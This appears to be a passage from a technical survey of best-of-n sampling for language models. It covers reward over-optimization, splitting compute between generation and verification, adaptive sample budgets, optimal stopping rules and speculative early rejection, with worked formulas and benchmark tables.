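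A second theorem shows that no method limited to sampling and scoring can do better by more than a logarithmic factor in the worst case. Best-of-n is therefore near-optimal for win rate, but only if n is chosen well. The best n depends on ε, which an operator cannot know without some trusted labels.

The choice of measure matters most when rare responses are extremely good or bad. A response that appears once in 10,000 samples barely affects the win rate but can dominate the expected reward. For answers that are either right or wrong, the two measures agree up to a constant factor, and tuned best-of-n is optimal according to both papers.

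Sriraman and Block also offer a simple variant in which increasing n does not increase over-optimization. It draws n candidates and returns a random one from the top 1/M of them, where the operator chooses M. With M = 10 and n = 100, it picks at random from the ten highest-scoring candidates. But a larger n brings little benefit, because the only term in the error bound that depends on n is 1/n. For someone trying to reduce inference cost, ordinary best-of-n with a smaller n makes more sense.

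The third paper, by Yu and colleagues, changes the score instead. Their pessimistic rule selects the candidate with the highest value of

$$\hat r(x,y)-\lambda\,\alpha(x,y),$$

where r̂ is the reward model's score, α measures how unusual the response looks to the reward model, and λ sets the size of the penalty. To compute α, they train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses and use its squared prediction error. This adds a cost of the same order as scoring. They prove that the rule raises the expected true reward above that of best-of-n, but only in a simplified setting where the true reward is linear and several other conditions hold.

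The experiments measure accuracy and use Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, one main reward model and a penalty trained only on GSM8K. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of varied reasoning tasks.

| Benchmark | Reward model, best n | Reward model, n = 512 | Reward model with penalty, n = 512 | Penalty alone, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
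| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The penalty helped on all three benchmarks at n = 512. On two of them, though, choosing the most typical response, without using the reward model's score, worked even better. This suggests that the reward model was a poor fit for those two tasks, and the penalty may help less with a better reward model.

### Splitting the budget between generation and verification

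Many verifiers are language models themselves, so checking a candidate can take as much compute as generating it. *When to Solve, When to Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) reports a fitted rule for dividing a compute budget C between generating solutions and verifying them. The best number of solutions grew as C^0.57 and the number of verifications per solution as C^0.39. Under this rule, ten times the compute means generating about 3.7 times as many solutions and running about 2.5 times as many verifications on each.

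Iyengar argues that no fixed rule works everywhere and proposes a planner called SPLIT. The operator first draws a pilot, typically 8 to 64 samples per problem, and labels each sample correct or wrong. From these, SPLIT estimates how difficulty varies, how often the verifier errs, and how strongly repeated verdicts agree. It then predicts the success rate of every combination of model, number of samples and number of checks within the budget, and picks the best.

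In one test, language models judged answers to MATH-500 and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each judge call used as much compute as one generation. The planner used half of the problems for its pilot and was tested on the other half. The table shows how many percentage points each rule fell below the best choice in hindsight.

| Rule | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| SPLIT | 0.06 | 0.02 |
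| Singhi and colleagues' exponents, adapted | 0.05 | 1.20 |
| One judge call per candidate | 0.10 | 2.58 |
| Nine judge calls per candidate | 1.69 | 3.84 |

The comparison puts the exponents at some disadvantage, because Singhi and colleagues fitted them for a different kind of verifier. SPLIT's performance can also depend on which version is used. For setting the acceptance threshold on SWE-bench Verified, the best version was 0.33 points below the optimum, but a simpler one was 2.36 points below, almost as bad as a fixed threshold. The method also depends on a pilot that resembles real use.

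Asking more judges and taking a majority vote is not always an improvement. With many samples, k calls give lower precision than one call when

$$\frac{F_k}{F_1}>\frac{T_k}{T_1},$$

where F_k and T_k are the probabilities that a majority of k calls accepts a wrong and a correct answer. In other words, voting hurts if it increases the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of correct ones.

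Iyengar gives an example in which 40% of answers are correct. Every call to a judge accepts the same 90% of the correct answers and rejects the other 10%. Of the wrong answers, 60% have a 75% chance of being accepted on each call, and the rest have a 5% chance. A single call therefore accepts 47% of wrong answers on average, which gives a precision of 56%. A majority vote over very many calls accepts the 60% of wrong answers that most calls accept, and precision falls to 50%.

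Something similar happened on MATH-500, where a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Going from one judge call to nine raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct ones. The precision ceiling fell on 61% of the problems, although its average hardly changed. On GPQA, the judges' errors were less alike, and nine calls cut the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a quarter. The success rate rose by 1.2 points with 4 samples and by 4.8 points with 64.

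The best type of scorer also depends on the task. On MATH-500, Weaver, which combines many weak verifiers into one score, selected a correct answer for 86% to 93% of problems, compared with about 81% for the judges. On GPQA, Weaver's accuracy was only about 43%, lower than that of a single judge call.

### Checking whether n is too large

Operators cannot see over-optimization in the average score of the selected responses, because that score rises with n even while accuracy falls. To detect it, they need a pool of responses with trusted labels, taken from known answers, stricter tests or expert judgements.

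With such a pool, the weighted sum used earlier to estimate the reward also estimates accuracy at every n. The operator still sorts the responses by score, but replaces each score in the sum with 1 if the response is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

Suppose five responses, in order of increasing score, are wrong, wrong, correct, correct and wrong. The estimated accuracy is 40% at n = 1, 50% at n = 2, 40% at n = 3, 20% at n = 4 and zero at n = 5. The average score rises throughout, but accuracy peaks at n = 2. A real check averages these curves over many prompts. If the averaged curve is nearly flat around its peak, the smallest n in the flat part gives nearly the same accuracy with the fewest samples.

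For a verifier that only accepts or rejects, part of the check needs no labels. If the verifier accepts a share s of a prompt's candidates, the chance that it has rejected all of them falls below 5% once n exceeds about 3/s, and further samples can add almost nothing. In the example with s = 0.14, this happens at about 21 samples. Labels are still needed to measure how many of the accepted answers are correct.

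For essays and other open-ended responses, people can compare the scorer's top choice from n samples with its top choice from n/4 samples, without knowing which is which. If they don't prefer the choice from n samples more than half the time, three quarters of the samples are wasted. Small differences take many comparisons to detect, about 400 to distinguish a 55% preference from an even split.

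## Choosing the number of samples for each prompt

With a fixed n, even the best one, a prompt whose first response is excellent gets as many samples as one whose first ten are poor. An operator can vary n by dividing a fixed total budget of samples among a batch of prompts, or by deciding, as scores come in for a single prompt, whether to draw more. Both decisions depend on the expected gain from the next sample.

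### Dividing a budget across a batch

Suppose the operator has K prompts and can afford n samples per prompt on average. If prompt i gets nᵢ samples and Vᵢ(nᵢ) is its expected best score, the problem is

$$\max_{n_1,\dots,n_K}\ \sum_{i=1}^{K} V_i(n_i) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{K} n_i \le nK.$$

*AdaBoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2026) gives an example with two prompts and a budget of 25 samples each. The model answers the first prompt correctly 95% of the time and the second 5% of the time, so it solves 1.72 prompts on average. Nearly all the samples for the first prompt are wasted, because one or two are usually enough to get a correct response, while the second prompt still fails 28% of the time. Drawing ten samples for each prompt and then giving the remaining 30 to whichever prompt has no correct response yet raises the average to 1.87.

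The general rule follows from the gain that one more sample brings after m samples:

$$\Delta_i(m) = V_i(m+1) - V_i(m).$$

This gain never grows with m, because a new response helps only if it beats the best so far, and the best so far never falls. The operator should therefore give each new sample to the prompt with the largest current Δ. Moving a sample to another prompt afterward cannot improve the result, because the loss on the first prompt is at least as large as the gain on the second. At the optimum, there is a threshold λ such that every sample drawn adds at least λ and no prompt's next sample would add more than λ.

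When the operator plans the whole allocation in advance and each answer is either correct or wrong, the gain is p(1 − p)^m, where p is the solve rate. In the example, the rule gives 2 samples to the first prompt and 48 to the second, which solves 1.91 prompts on average. The plan beats the pilot-based scheme because it assumes the operator already knows both solve rates.

After m samples, the gain from one more is largest for prompts with a solve rate of p = 1/(m + 1), so a fifth sample helps most on prompts that the model solves 20% of the time. The rule therefore doesn't always favor the hardest prompts. If a prompt's solve rate is 0.1%, the gain from each sample is at most 0.001, and the rule may give that prompt no samples.

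### Estimating the gains

In practice the operator has to estimate the gains. *Learning How Hard to Think* (Damani et al., 2024) trains a separate model to predict them from the prompt, so the system can divide the budget before it generates anything. According to Raman and colleagues, the method targets large batches with few samples per prompt and brings no significant improvement when the budget per prompt is large. The predictor also needs retraining whenever the subject matter, language model, decoding settings or budget changes. Raman and colleagues did not compare it with their own method, partly because they would have had to train a small network for every combination of budget, model pairing and dataset. They put the total at 216,000 networks, although the numbers they give multiply to 21,600.

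AdaBoN needs no training. It first draws d pilot responses for every prompt and estimates each prompt's score distribution by placing a small Gaussian curve on every observed score and averaging the curves. It then simulates further draws from these estimates, computes the expected gains, and allocates the rest of the budget in one step with the greedy rule. The pilot responses remain candidates for the final answer. The procedure takes two rounds of generation.

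In the main test, each batch had five prompts and a budget averaging 120 samples per prompt. The pilot used 75% of that budget, or 90 samples per prompt, so AdaBoN could allocate only the remaining 150 samples freely. Raman and colleagues added up the best score for each prompt in a batch and compared the total with the total under uniform allocation. Across 12 pairings of language model and reward model, AdaBoN's median chance of having the higher total was between 54% and 62%. Its advantage grew when batches had more prompts.

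The AdaBoN paper also describes the method as competitive with uniform budgets 20% larger, which is probably too generous. The figure comes from adding up the probabilities that AdaBoN with 120 samples per prompt does at least as well as uniform allocation with each budget from 1 to 240. The totals had medians of 148 to 153. But for a single prompt with continuous scores, uniform allocation with 120 samples would itself total about 131, not 120, because it matches or beats N samples with probability 120/(120 + N).

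Adding raw scores across prompts is also a problem because the scores are not comparable. Prompts whose scores vary widely get extra samples even if the variation matters little to users. On a percentile scale, the best of n samples has the same expected score for every prompt, n/(n + 1), so the allocation can only exploit differences in how high each prompt's pilot samples happened to rank.

Nguyen (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning*, uses agreement between answers as the signal and needs no reward model. The system draws K pilot answers per question (K now counts answers, not prompts) and measures their disagreement by the normalized entropy

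$$H = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{a}\hat q(a)\log \hat q(a),$$

where q̂(a) is the share of pilot answers equal to a. H is 0 if all the answers agree and 1 if they all differ. The method converts this into an assumed solve rate of e^(−H), applies the greedy rule, and picks the final answer by majority vote.

With the default of two pilot answers per question, questions whose answers match get no more samples, and the others share the remaining budget equally. For example, with four questions and 16 samples, two questions might stop at two samples each, while the other two get six each in total.

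The table gives average accuracy over five reasoning benchmarks at four samples per question. Adaptive-Consistency is an earlier method that stops sampling answers to a question once the vote is clear enough.

| Model | Uniform | Adaptive-Consistency | Nguyen's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.0% | 45.2% | 47.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 45.5% | 47.0% | 47.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 61.8% | 62.9% |

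Averaged over the five models tested, the gain over uniform allocation reached 2.3 percentage points, and the gains came mostly at budgets of four to eight samples per question. The largest gain on a single benchmark was 5.5 points, but on a formal logic test the smallest model did slightly worse than with uniform allocation. The method works only where answers can match exactly, so it cannot allocate samples for essays.

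### When to stop on a single prompt

A chat service usually has to answer each prompt as it arrives, so it must decide when to stop sampling without comparing prompts. The standard model for this decision is the Pandora's box problem, which Martin Weitzman solved in the 1970s. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) describes an agent facing closed boxes with random rewards from known distributions. The agent pays money to open a box and see its reward, and may stop at any time and keep one of the revealed rewards. In best-of-n, each generation is a box and its score is the reward.

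Weitzman's solution gives each closed box a number, now called its Gittins index. This is the value G at which opening the box would bring an expected improvement exactly equal to its cost:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(R-G,\,0)\big] = c.$$

The agent opens the box with the highest index and stops once the best reward in hand exceeds every remaining index.

The index can rank a riskier option higher than a one-step calculation would. Suppose the agent already holds a reward of 10, and opening either of two boxes costs 1. Box A contains 14 with probability 1/2, box B contains 18 with probability 1/5, and each is otherwise empty. Opening only A improves the result by 1 on average after the cost, and opening only B improves it by 0.6. But the index is 12 for A and 13 for B, and starting with B gives a slightly better expected total, 11.4 instead of 11.3, because the agent can still open A if B is empty.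 An operator deciding which of two language models to sample from next faces the same kind of choice.

With a single model, all the boxes are alike and so the threshold never changes. Replacing scores with their percentiles makes each draw U uniform between 0 and 1. If the best percentile so far is u, one more draw improves it on average by

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(U-u,\,0)\big] = \int_u^1 (v-u)\,dv = \frac{(1-u)^2}{2}.$$

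Setting this equal to the cost c per sample gives the stopping threshold

$$u^{*} = 1-\sqrt{2c},$$

for any c below 1/2. Looking one draw ahead is enough here. If another draw isn't worth its cost now, it will not become worthwhile later, because the best percentile never falls.

Each draw passes the threshold with probability √(2c), independently of the others, so the expected number of draws is

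$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2c}}.$$

The accepted response's percentile is uniformly distributed between the threshold and 1, so its average is the midpoint, 1 − √(2c)/2. At c = 0.01, the system stops at the first response above a percentile of 0.86, which takes 7.1 draws on average and gives an average percentile of 0.93. The best fixed n for this c is 9, which gives an average percentile of only 0.90.

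To match best-of-16, the stopping rule needs an average percentile of 16/17. Writing T̄ for the expected number of draws,

$$1-\frac{1}{2\bar T} = \frac{16}{17} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \bar T = \frac{17}{2} = 8.5.$$

The rule saves an average of 7.5 of 16 samples, or 47%. For general n it needs (n + 1)/2 draws on average, so the average saving is always slightly less than half, even with a perfectly known distribution. The number of draws varies a lot between requests. At this threshold, 12% of requests stop after one response, but 13% draw more than 16 and about 5% draw more than 24.

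On the percentile scale, every prompt has the same threshold and the same expected number of draws, so the system saves samples only when a good response happens to come early, not by recognizing easy prompts.

The maximum saving differs for raw rewards. If scores are exponentially distributed with scale s, the threshold is s log(s/c) and the expected number of draws is s/c, so prompts with more variable scores get more samples. Matching the expected reward of best-of-16 on one such prompt takes 10.8 draws on average, about a third fewer.

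### Stopping with an unknown reward distribution

A real system doesn't know the score distribution for a new prompt and must estimate it from samples, even though the goal is to draw fewer of them. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) estimates the distribution optimistically. After a minimum number of responses, the method exponentiates the scores and fits an exponential curve to those above the median. It then computes the stopping threshold from the upper end of the fitted tail's confidence range. Uncertainty therefore leads to more sampling, and the threshold stabilizes as scores accumulate.

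To make one cost usable for all prompts, they convert each score v into an "acceptance rate",

$$\min\left\{\frac{2e^{v}}{e^{v}+e^{\kappa}},\ 1\right\},$$

where κ is the estimated 99th percentile of the prompt's scores. A response that scores at least κ counts as fully acceptable, and one that scores a point lower gets 54%. Operators who cannot put a price on a sample can set a target acceptance rate instead.

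They tested the method on 200 prompts with four language models and two reward models, using 960 stored responses for each combination. For target rates of 0.75 and above, it used 15% to 35% fewer samples than best-of-n, with larger savings at stricter targets. The baseline was demanding because it used, for each prompt, the fixed n that reached the same average acceptance rate as the method on that prompt, and no operator could choose n that well in advance. When both methods used the same average number of samples, the adaptive method produced the higher score more than 54% of the time at most cost settings.

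*BEACON* (2025), by Wan and colleagues, uses a Bayesian model that assumes a prompt's scores are Gaussian with unknown mean and variance. It starts with a prior over both and updates it after each response. It needs to store only the best score so far and the current estimates of the mean and standard deviation. It stops when the expected marginal gain from continuing falls below the cost of a sample, or when it reaches a cap.

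In LAND (2026), Oostermeijer and Jones fit a mixture of score distributions on a set of calibration prompts. Their system stops sampling when the expected improvement falls below a threshold, which they set so that the average number of samples meets a target. This threshold acts like λ in batch allocation and lets prompts share a budget even though they arrive one at a time.

Manvi and colleagues (2024) fine-tune the language model to predict the probability that one of its responses would win or tie against a newly sampled one, which is roughly the response's percentile. If no response's predicted probability passes a fixed threshold, the system draws another batch, and each batch is larger than the last by a constant factor.

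### Two batches instead of many

The main objection to these rules is that they increase latency. On an idle server, generating 16 candidates in parallel takes little longer than generating one, but generating 8.5 candidates one after another takes several times as long. Jacobson and colleagues argue that doubling a user's wait to halve the compute is rarely worthwhile.

Drawing in batches reduces the wait but complicates the theory. In *Batched Pandora's Box*, Dughmi, Kalayci and colleagues (2026) study a general version of the problem in which each batch has a set-up cost and a maximum size. They rule out most simple heuristics and prove that even approximating the best policy is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist. They do find algorithms that come within a constant factor of the optimum if allowed to exceed its set-up costs by a constant factor. The problem is much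 easier with one known score distribution and no limit on the number of batches, because the best policy is then to draw batches of one fixed size until a score passes a fixed threshold.

Jacobson and colleagues allow at most two batches. The system draws a first batch and records both its best score and the time it took. If the best response is at percentile u, a second batch of N responses is expected to improve it by

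$$\mathrm{EI}(u,N) = \int_u^1 (1-v^N)\,dv = \frac{N}{N+1}-u+\frac{u^{N+1}}{N+1}.$$

The system chooses the N that maximizes

$$\mathrm{EI}(u,N)-\lambda_{\text{gen}}N-\lambda_{\text{lat}}\hat T(N),$$

where the two λ's are the prices of a generation and of a second, and T̂(N) is the predicted latency of the second batch. If the maximum is positive, it draws the batch. Otherwise it returns the best response so far.

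The prediction T̂ uses the first batch's latency because whatever slowed that batch, such as a busy server or a long prompt, will probably slow the second too. The system doesn't need access to the server's internal state.

Suppose the best response in the first batch is at the 90th percentile, the second batch would have 16 responses, and the penalties are 0.001 per response and 0.005 per second. The expected improvement is 0.051 and the penalty for the responses is 0.016, which leaves 0.035, so the second batch is worthwhile if it is expected to take less than about 7 seconds. If the system expects the second batch to take as long as the first, it would continue after a 3-second first batch and stop after a 10-second one.

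The percentile u is unknown in practice. Jacobson and colleagues first estimate it with the same kind of tail fit as Kalayci and colleagues. This fit overestimates u, especially for small batches, which would make the system stop too early, so they correct the estimate with a regression model trained on other prompts that have many scored responses.

They simulated the rule on stored scores from 24 combinations of language model, reward model and prompt set. They computed latencies with their simple model described earlier, in which β is the share of latency that grows with batch size. The table shows the rule's savings in generations-equivalent cost (generations plus latency converted into generations) when it matched the quality of best-of-40. The "Average latency only" column shows the savings for the same two-batch rule without the latency measurement, and the last column shows them for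 a rule that is given the exact value of u.

| Value of a second, in generations | β | Average latency only | Measured latency | Measured latency, u known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 10.1% | 10.1% | 25.0% |
| 10 | 0 | −0.3% | 0.5% | 4.1% |
| 10 | 0.5 | −0.5% | 2.6% | 11.3% |
| 10 | 1 | 10.3% | 14.0% | 28.2% |
| 100 | 0.5 | −0.1% | 2.6% | 6.5% |
| 100 | 1 | 9.9% | 28.2% | 39.6% |

If latency doesn't matter, the two-batch rule saves 10% of generations, compared with 49% for ideal one-at-a-time stopping. At the intermediate β that Jacobson and colleagues consider typical, the two-batch rule saves under 3%. Savings are large only when latency is proportional to batch size, as on a full server that has to decode candidates one after another.

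The conditions in the table also favor the rule. Latency varied widely, and the second batch's base latency was always the same as the first's. The rule saved less when latencies varied less or were harder to predict. The simulation also assumes that requests using the rule are a small share of the server's traffic. AI tools wrote most of the simulation code, and the researchers state that they did not review all of it line by line. Nobody has yet shown these savings on a live server. If the rule works there, users who arrive at busy times will get fewer candidates and somewhat worse answers.

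### Signs that an adaptive rule is failing

A small pilot can badly misjudge how much scores vary. Suppose scores are Gaussian and another sample is worth drawing only if it is expected to raise the best score by at least 5% of the standard deviation. The system should then stop at the first response that scores above a threshold of about 1.25 standard deviations over the mean, which takes 9.5 draws on average. If it estimates the standard deviation at half its true value, it sets the threshold at only 0.45 true standard deviations and stops after about 3 draws. The responses it returns then average 1.1 standard deviations above the mean instead of 1.7. With four pilot samples, an underestimate at least this large happens about one time in seven. Larger pilots are more accurate but leave less of the budget to allocate, which is why AdaBoN could allocate only a quarter of its samples freely.

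More elaborate estimates are not always better. In Nguyen's tests, a method that recalculated the best use of each sample before drawing it did worse than uniform allocation on all three models in the earlier table. Asking the language model whether a question was easy or hard also did worse on two of the three.

Rules can also stop sampling on prompts that more samples would have solved. If a model answers a question correctly half the time and gives one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, two pilot answers agree on that wrong answer in 9% of cases. Nguyen's default rule then stops, although a vote over more samples would probably have found the correct answer. Percentile rules have a related weakness, because the 95th percentile of a model's responses may still be poor if the model is bad at the task. Operators can check for both problems by running a random share of the stopped prompts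 to the full n and counting how often the answer improves.

A threshold tuned on one scorer may fail on another. In Jacobson and colleagues' data, the typical standard deviation of scores for one prompt was between 0.63 and 0.97 for two of the reward models but below 0.01 for the third, ArmoRM. The tail fit exponentiates the scores, so it depends on their scale. Without rescaling, its error in estimating percentiles was more than one and a half times as large on ArmoRM. Pass-or-fail scores need a different calculation because their percentiles are not uniform.

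Difficulty signals may not transfer either. *Interpretable Adaptive Sampling for LLM Test-Time Scaling* (Kashaniyan and Jannesari, 2026) sets n for each prompt using hand-written rules based on features such as length and density of mathematical symbols. Compared with a fixed n of 8, the rules used 11% to 15% fewer samples on MATH but only 1% to 4% fewer on GSM8K. MATH was harder for both models tested, so the harder problems got fewer samples. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy on MATH fell from 31.5% to 29.7%.

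A fixed n of 7 would also have saved 12.5%, without any rules. Savings figures mean little if the baseline n is higher than it needs to be. If 16 samples are enough for an application, a method that averages 12 saves 25%, but the same method appears to save 81% when compared with best-of-64. Evaluations should therefore also compare the adaptive method with a fixed n equal to its average number of samples, using the same scorer and prompts. If the adaptive method doesn't give better answers than that baseline, the saving comes from using a smaller n, not from adapting n to each prompt.

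## Stopping weak candidates before they finish

Early rejection runs all the candidates in parallel and stops the weakest ones partway through, so it doesn't lengthen the wait as adaptive stopping does. It depends on partial scores (the scorer's values for unfinished candidates) predicting final scores well enough to rank the candidates.

Sun and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt that asks how to hack into someone's bank account. One candidate opens with a refusal and scores 2.92 partway through and 8.19 at the end. Another starts to describe how hackers work and scores −1.88 partway through and −0.50 at the end, so the two candidates rank in the same order both times.

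They also generated 1,000 responses to one prompt with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and scored each after 256 tokens and again at the end. If they had stopped every response that scored below the eventual winner at 256 tokens, they would have saved 85.5% of the tokens and returned the same answer. No system can apply this cutoff, because the winner is known only after all the responses have finished. A cutoff from another prompt doesn't help either, since scores are not comparable across prompts.

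### Speculative rejection

Sun and colleagues' method, speculative rejection, replaces the unknown cutoff with a fixed fraction α of candidates to drop.

1. Start a batch that is much too large to finish in the GPU's memory.
2. Generate until the memory is nearly full.
3. Score every partial response with the reward model. Responses that have already ended get their final score.
4. Drop the lowest-scoring fraction α, which frees memory for the others.
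5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every remaining candidate has ended, then return the one with the highest final score.

Suppose the system starts 512 candidates, each of which would take 800 tokens, and drops half of those still running after 100, 200 and 400 tokens.

| Token positions | Candidates running | Tokens generated | Tokens in the cache at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 512 | 51,200 | 51,200 |
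| 101–200 | 256 | 25,600 | 51,200 |
| 201–400 | 128 | 25,600 | 51,200 |
| 401–800 | 64 | 25,600 | 51,200 |

The total is 128,000 tokens, compared with 409,600 for best-of-512. Each checkpoint comes at twice the length of the previous one because halving the batch leaves room in the KV cache for the remaining candidates to double in length.

The saving looks larger when measured in GPUs than in tokens. The cache never holds more than 51,200 generated tokens, enough for 64 complete candidates. Running best-of-512 in one pass would take eight such GPUs, so the schedule cuts tokens by a factor of 3.2 but GPUs by a factor of 8. With five halvings instead of three, the factors are about 9 for tokens and 32 for GPUs.

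The possible gain in quality also depends on the baseline. The same 128,000 tokens could generate 160 complete candidates. If final scores are Gaussian, the best of 160 averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 512 averages 3.04. Perfect early rejection therefore gains 0.37 standard deviations over the best of 160 candidates, which use the same number of tokens, and 0.70 over the best of the 64 that fit in the same memory.

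These figures leave out scoring, which can cancel most of the saving. A reward model without its own cache rereads each survivor's whole text at every checkpoint. In the example, it processes 204,800 response tokens, half as many as in best-of-512. If the reward model is as large as the language model, generation and scoring together process 59% fewer tokens than best-of-512. But the schedule also makes 960 scoring calls instead of 512. If the prompt has 1,000 tokens and the reward model rereads it on every call, the total is only 3% lower than for best-of-512.

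### The chance of losing the best candidate

The candidate that would have won has to survive every round. If q₁, q₂, … are its chances of surviving each round, given that it has survived the earlier ones, then

$$\Pr(\text{best candidate survives}) = q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_k.$$

At 95% per round, it survives three rounds with probability 86% and five rounds with probability 77%.

We can estimate the risk in one round if partial and final scores are jointly Gaussian with correlation ρ. Suppose the eventual winner finishes z standard deviations above the mean. Its partial score then averages ρz on the same scale, with a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²), and it lands in the top half with probability

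$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\rho z}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For the best of 512, z is about 3.04. The chance of surviving the first halving is then 87% at ρ = 0.35, 96% at ρ = 0.5 and 99.9% at ρ = 0.7. A harsher cut is much riskier. At ρ = 0.5, keeping only the top eighth would retain the winner about 67% of the time. Later rounds need a higher correlation for the same safety, because the weakest rivals have already gone.

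Losing the winner usually lowers the final score only slightly. In the Gaussian case, the second best of 512 candidates scores about 0.3 standard deviations below the best, which is roughly what the best of 200 would score. Operators should therefore judge a schedule by the final score it achieves as well as by how often it keeps the winner.

### What the experiments showed

Sun and colleagues tested speculative rejection on one H100 GPU, using 100 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a set of everyday instructions. One H100 could also hold an ordinary batch of 120 complete responses, so they started with best-of-120 as the baseline and doubled n up to 3,840, counting one GPU for every 120 responses. They claim that speculative rejection on one GPU matches best-of-n on 16 to 32 GPUs, based on results from Llama-3-8B paired with a Mistral-7B reward model. A smaller α gave higher rewards but took slightly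 longer.

Part of speculative rejection's advantage may come from software. It ran on a purpose-built inference engine, while the best-of-n baseline used the standard generation function in Hugging Face's Transformers library. A separate test used the average log-probability of a response's tokens as its score, which requires no reward model. With Mistral-7B, speculative rejection took less than half as long as best-of-120, even though it started with more candidates. Sun and colleagues attribute this speedup partly to the library's inefficient handling of grouped-query attention. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, speculative rejection took 2.4 times as long as best-of-120. Running the best-of-n baseline on a modern serving system that shares the prompt among candidates would make the comparison more informative.

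They also asked GPT-4-Turbo to compare the responses with those from best-of-120. The table gives the win rates, with α set to 0.5 for speculative rejection.

| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-960 | 67.5% | 59.2% | 50.4% |
| Best-of-1920 | 75.2% | 60.6% | 51.9% |
| Best-of-3840 | 76.1% | 59.2% | 53.4% |
| Speculative rejection | 69.4% | 73.6% | 55.5% |

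With Mistral-7B, speculative rejection did worse than best-of-3840 and was closer to best-of-960. With Llama-3-8B, it did much better than best-of-3840, which is surprising for a method meant to approximate a large n. The results have no error bars, but with 100 prompts, a win rate near 70% has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so the Mistral-7B gap could be due to chance. The Llama-3-8B gap probably isn't due to chance, but nobody has explained it.

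The instruction-tuned model gained least. Sun and colleagues attribute this to its shorter responses, which end before many rejection rounds can take place. This result is more relevant to chat systems, which mostly run instruction-tuned models. The table also shows that a higher reward can bring little improvement in judged quality. By the reward model's own scores, best-of-3840 should beat a separate best-of-120 about 97% of the time, but GPT-4-Turbo judged it better only 53% to 76% of the time.

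### What a partial score should measure

Ideally, a partial score would be the expected final score given the text so far,

$$v(x, y_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) \mid y_{\le t}\big],$$

where y≤t is the first t tokens. This quantity depends on the language model as well as the text, because a stronger model may recover from an opening that a weaker one cannot.

To choose which of a prompt's candidates to stop, a scorer only has to rank them correctly. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) applies this to coding agents, whose patches cannot be tested until the agents submit them. A language model scores the unfinished runs against criteria written for the task. If its scores are all too high or too low by the same amount, the same runs continue.

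*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) shows that the exact expected score is the optimal target when the system commits to one prefix and returns one completion of it. It is not quite the right target when several candidates survive, because best-of-n keeps the maximum. As in the Pandora's box problem, a risky candidate can then be worth more than its average score suggests. For example, if a finished candidate has scored 6, a prefix that is certain to score 5 cannot win, but one with a 20% chance of scoring 8 and otherwise 0 can.

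According to the same paper, pruning is safe only if the check is sound, meaning that it rejects a prefix only when no continuation can succeed. A proof checker can provide such a check if the model cannot go back and change an invalid step. Learned scorers generally do not guarantee that a rejected prefix would have failed.

Ordinary reward models can be very poor at scoring unfinished text, because their training uses only the score at the end of a response. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trained reward models on pairs of responses and tested whether they could pick the better response after seeing only the first half of each. Seven ordinary models were right 48% to 60% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, compared with 84% to 94% on complete responses.

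This seems to conflict with Sun and colleagues' finding that partial and final rewards correlate substantially. The difference may come partly from where the text is cut. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (2024) finds that ordinary reward models remain accurate on segments that are complete in meaning. Scoring candidates at the end of a sentence or step may therefore work much better than scoring them in the middle of a phrase.

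Nikulkov instead trains the reward model to predict the final score throughout the response. He adds two penalties to the usual training loss:

$$\sum_{t}\big(r(x,y_{\le t})-r(x,y)\big)^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{t}\big(r(x,y_{\le t})-r(x,y_{\le t+1})\big)^2.$$

The first penalty pulls each partial score towards the final score, and is lowest when the partial score equals the expected final score. The second pulls each partial score towards the next one. In both, training adjusts only the earlier score and treats the later one as fixed. With a 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy on half responses rose from 60.1% to 88.9%, while accuracy on full responses stayed at about 93.5%. A 1.7-billion-parameter model improved only from 52.3% to 57.6%. *From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) also trains on partial responses so that their scores agree with the scores of the complete responses.

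The predictions are still approximate, and Nikulkov tested them on ranking, error detection and reinforcement learning, but not on early rejection. Sun and colleagues also suggest using such scorers. A direct comparison on the same prompts would show how much the scorers help.

### Rejecting in the middle of a reasoning step

Process reward models seem well suited to stopping weak candidates early, because developers train them to score unfinished solutions. The score is often interpreted as the probability that the solution will end in a correct answer, as in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026). These models normally score text at the end of a reasoning step.

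*Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses a reward model to score candidate steps before they are complete. The system generates the first 32, 64 or 128 tokens of each step, finishes only those with the best scores, and branches from them, so it is a form of tree search.

They explain the predictive power of partial scores with a simple model in which each token adds an independent random amount to the score. After t of T tokens, the partial and final totals share t terms, so their correlation is

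$$\rho = \sqrt{t/T}.$$

A correlation of 0.8 then requires 64% of the text. In their measurements, the correlation exceeded 0.78 after 32 tokens and 0.9 after 64. But "final" here means the end of the current step, not the end of the answer. The formula gives 0.78 at 32 tokens only if a step has about 53 tokens, so more than half of the step was already written by then. These correlations therefore don't justify rejecting a long answer after 32 tokens.

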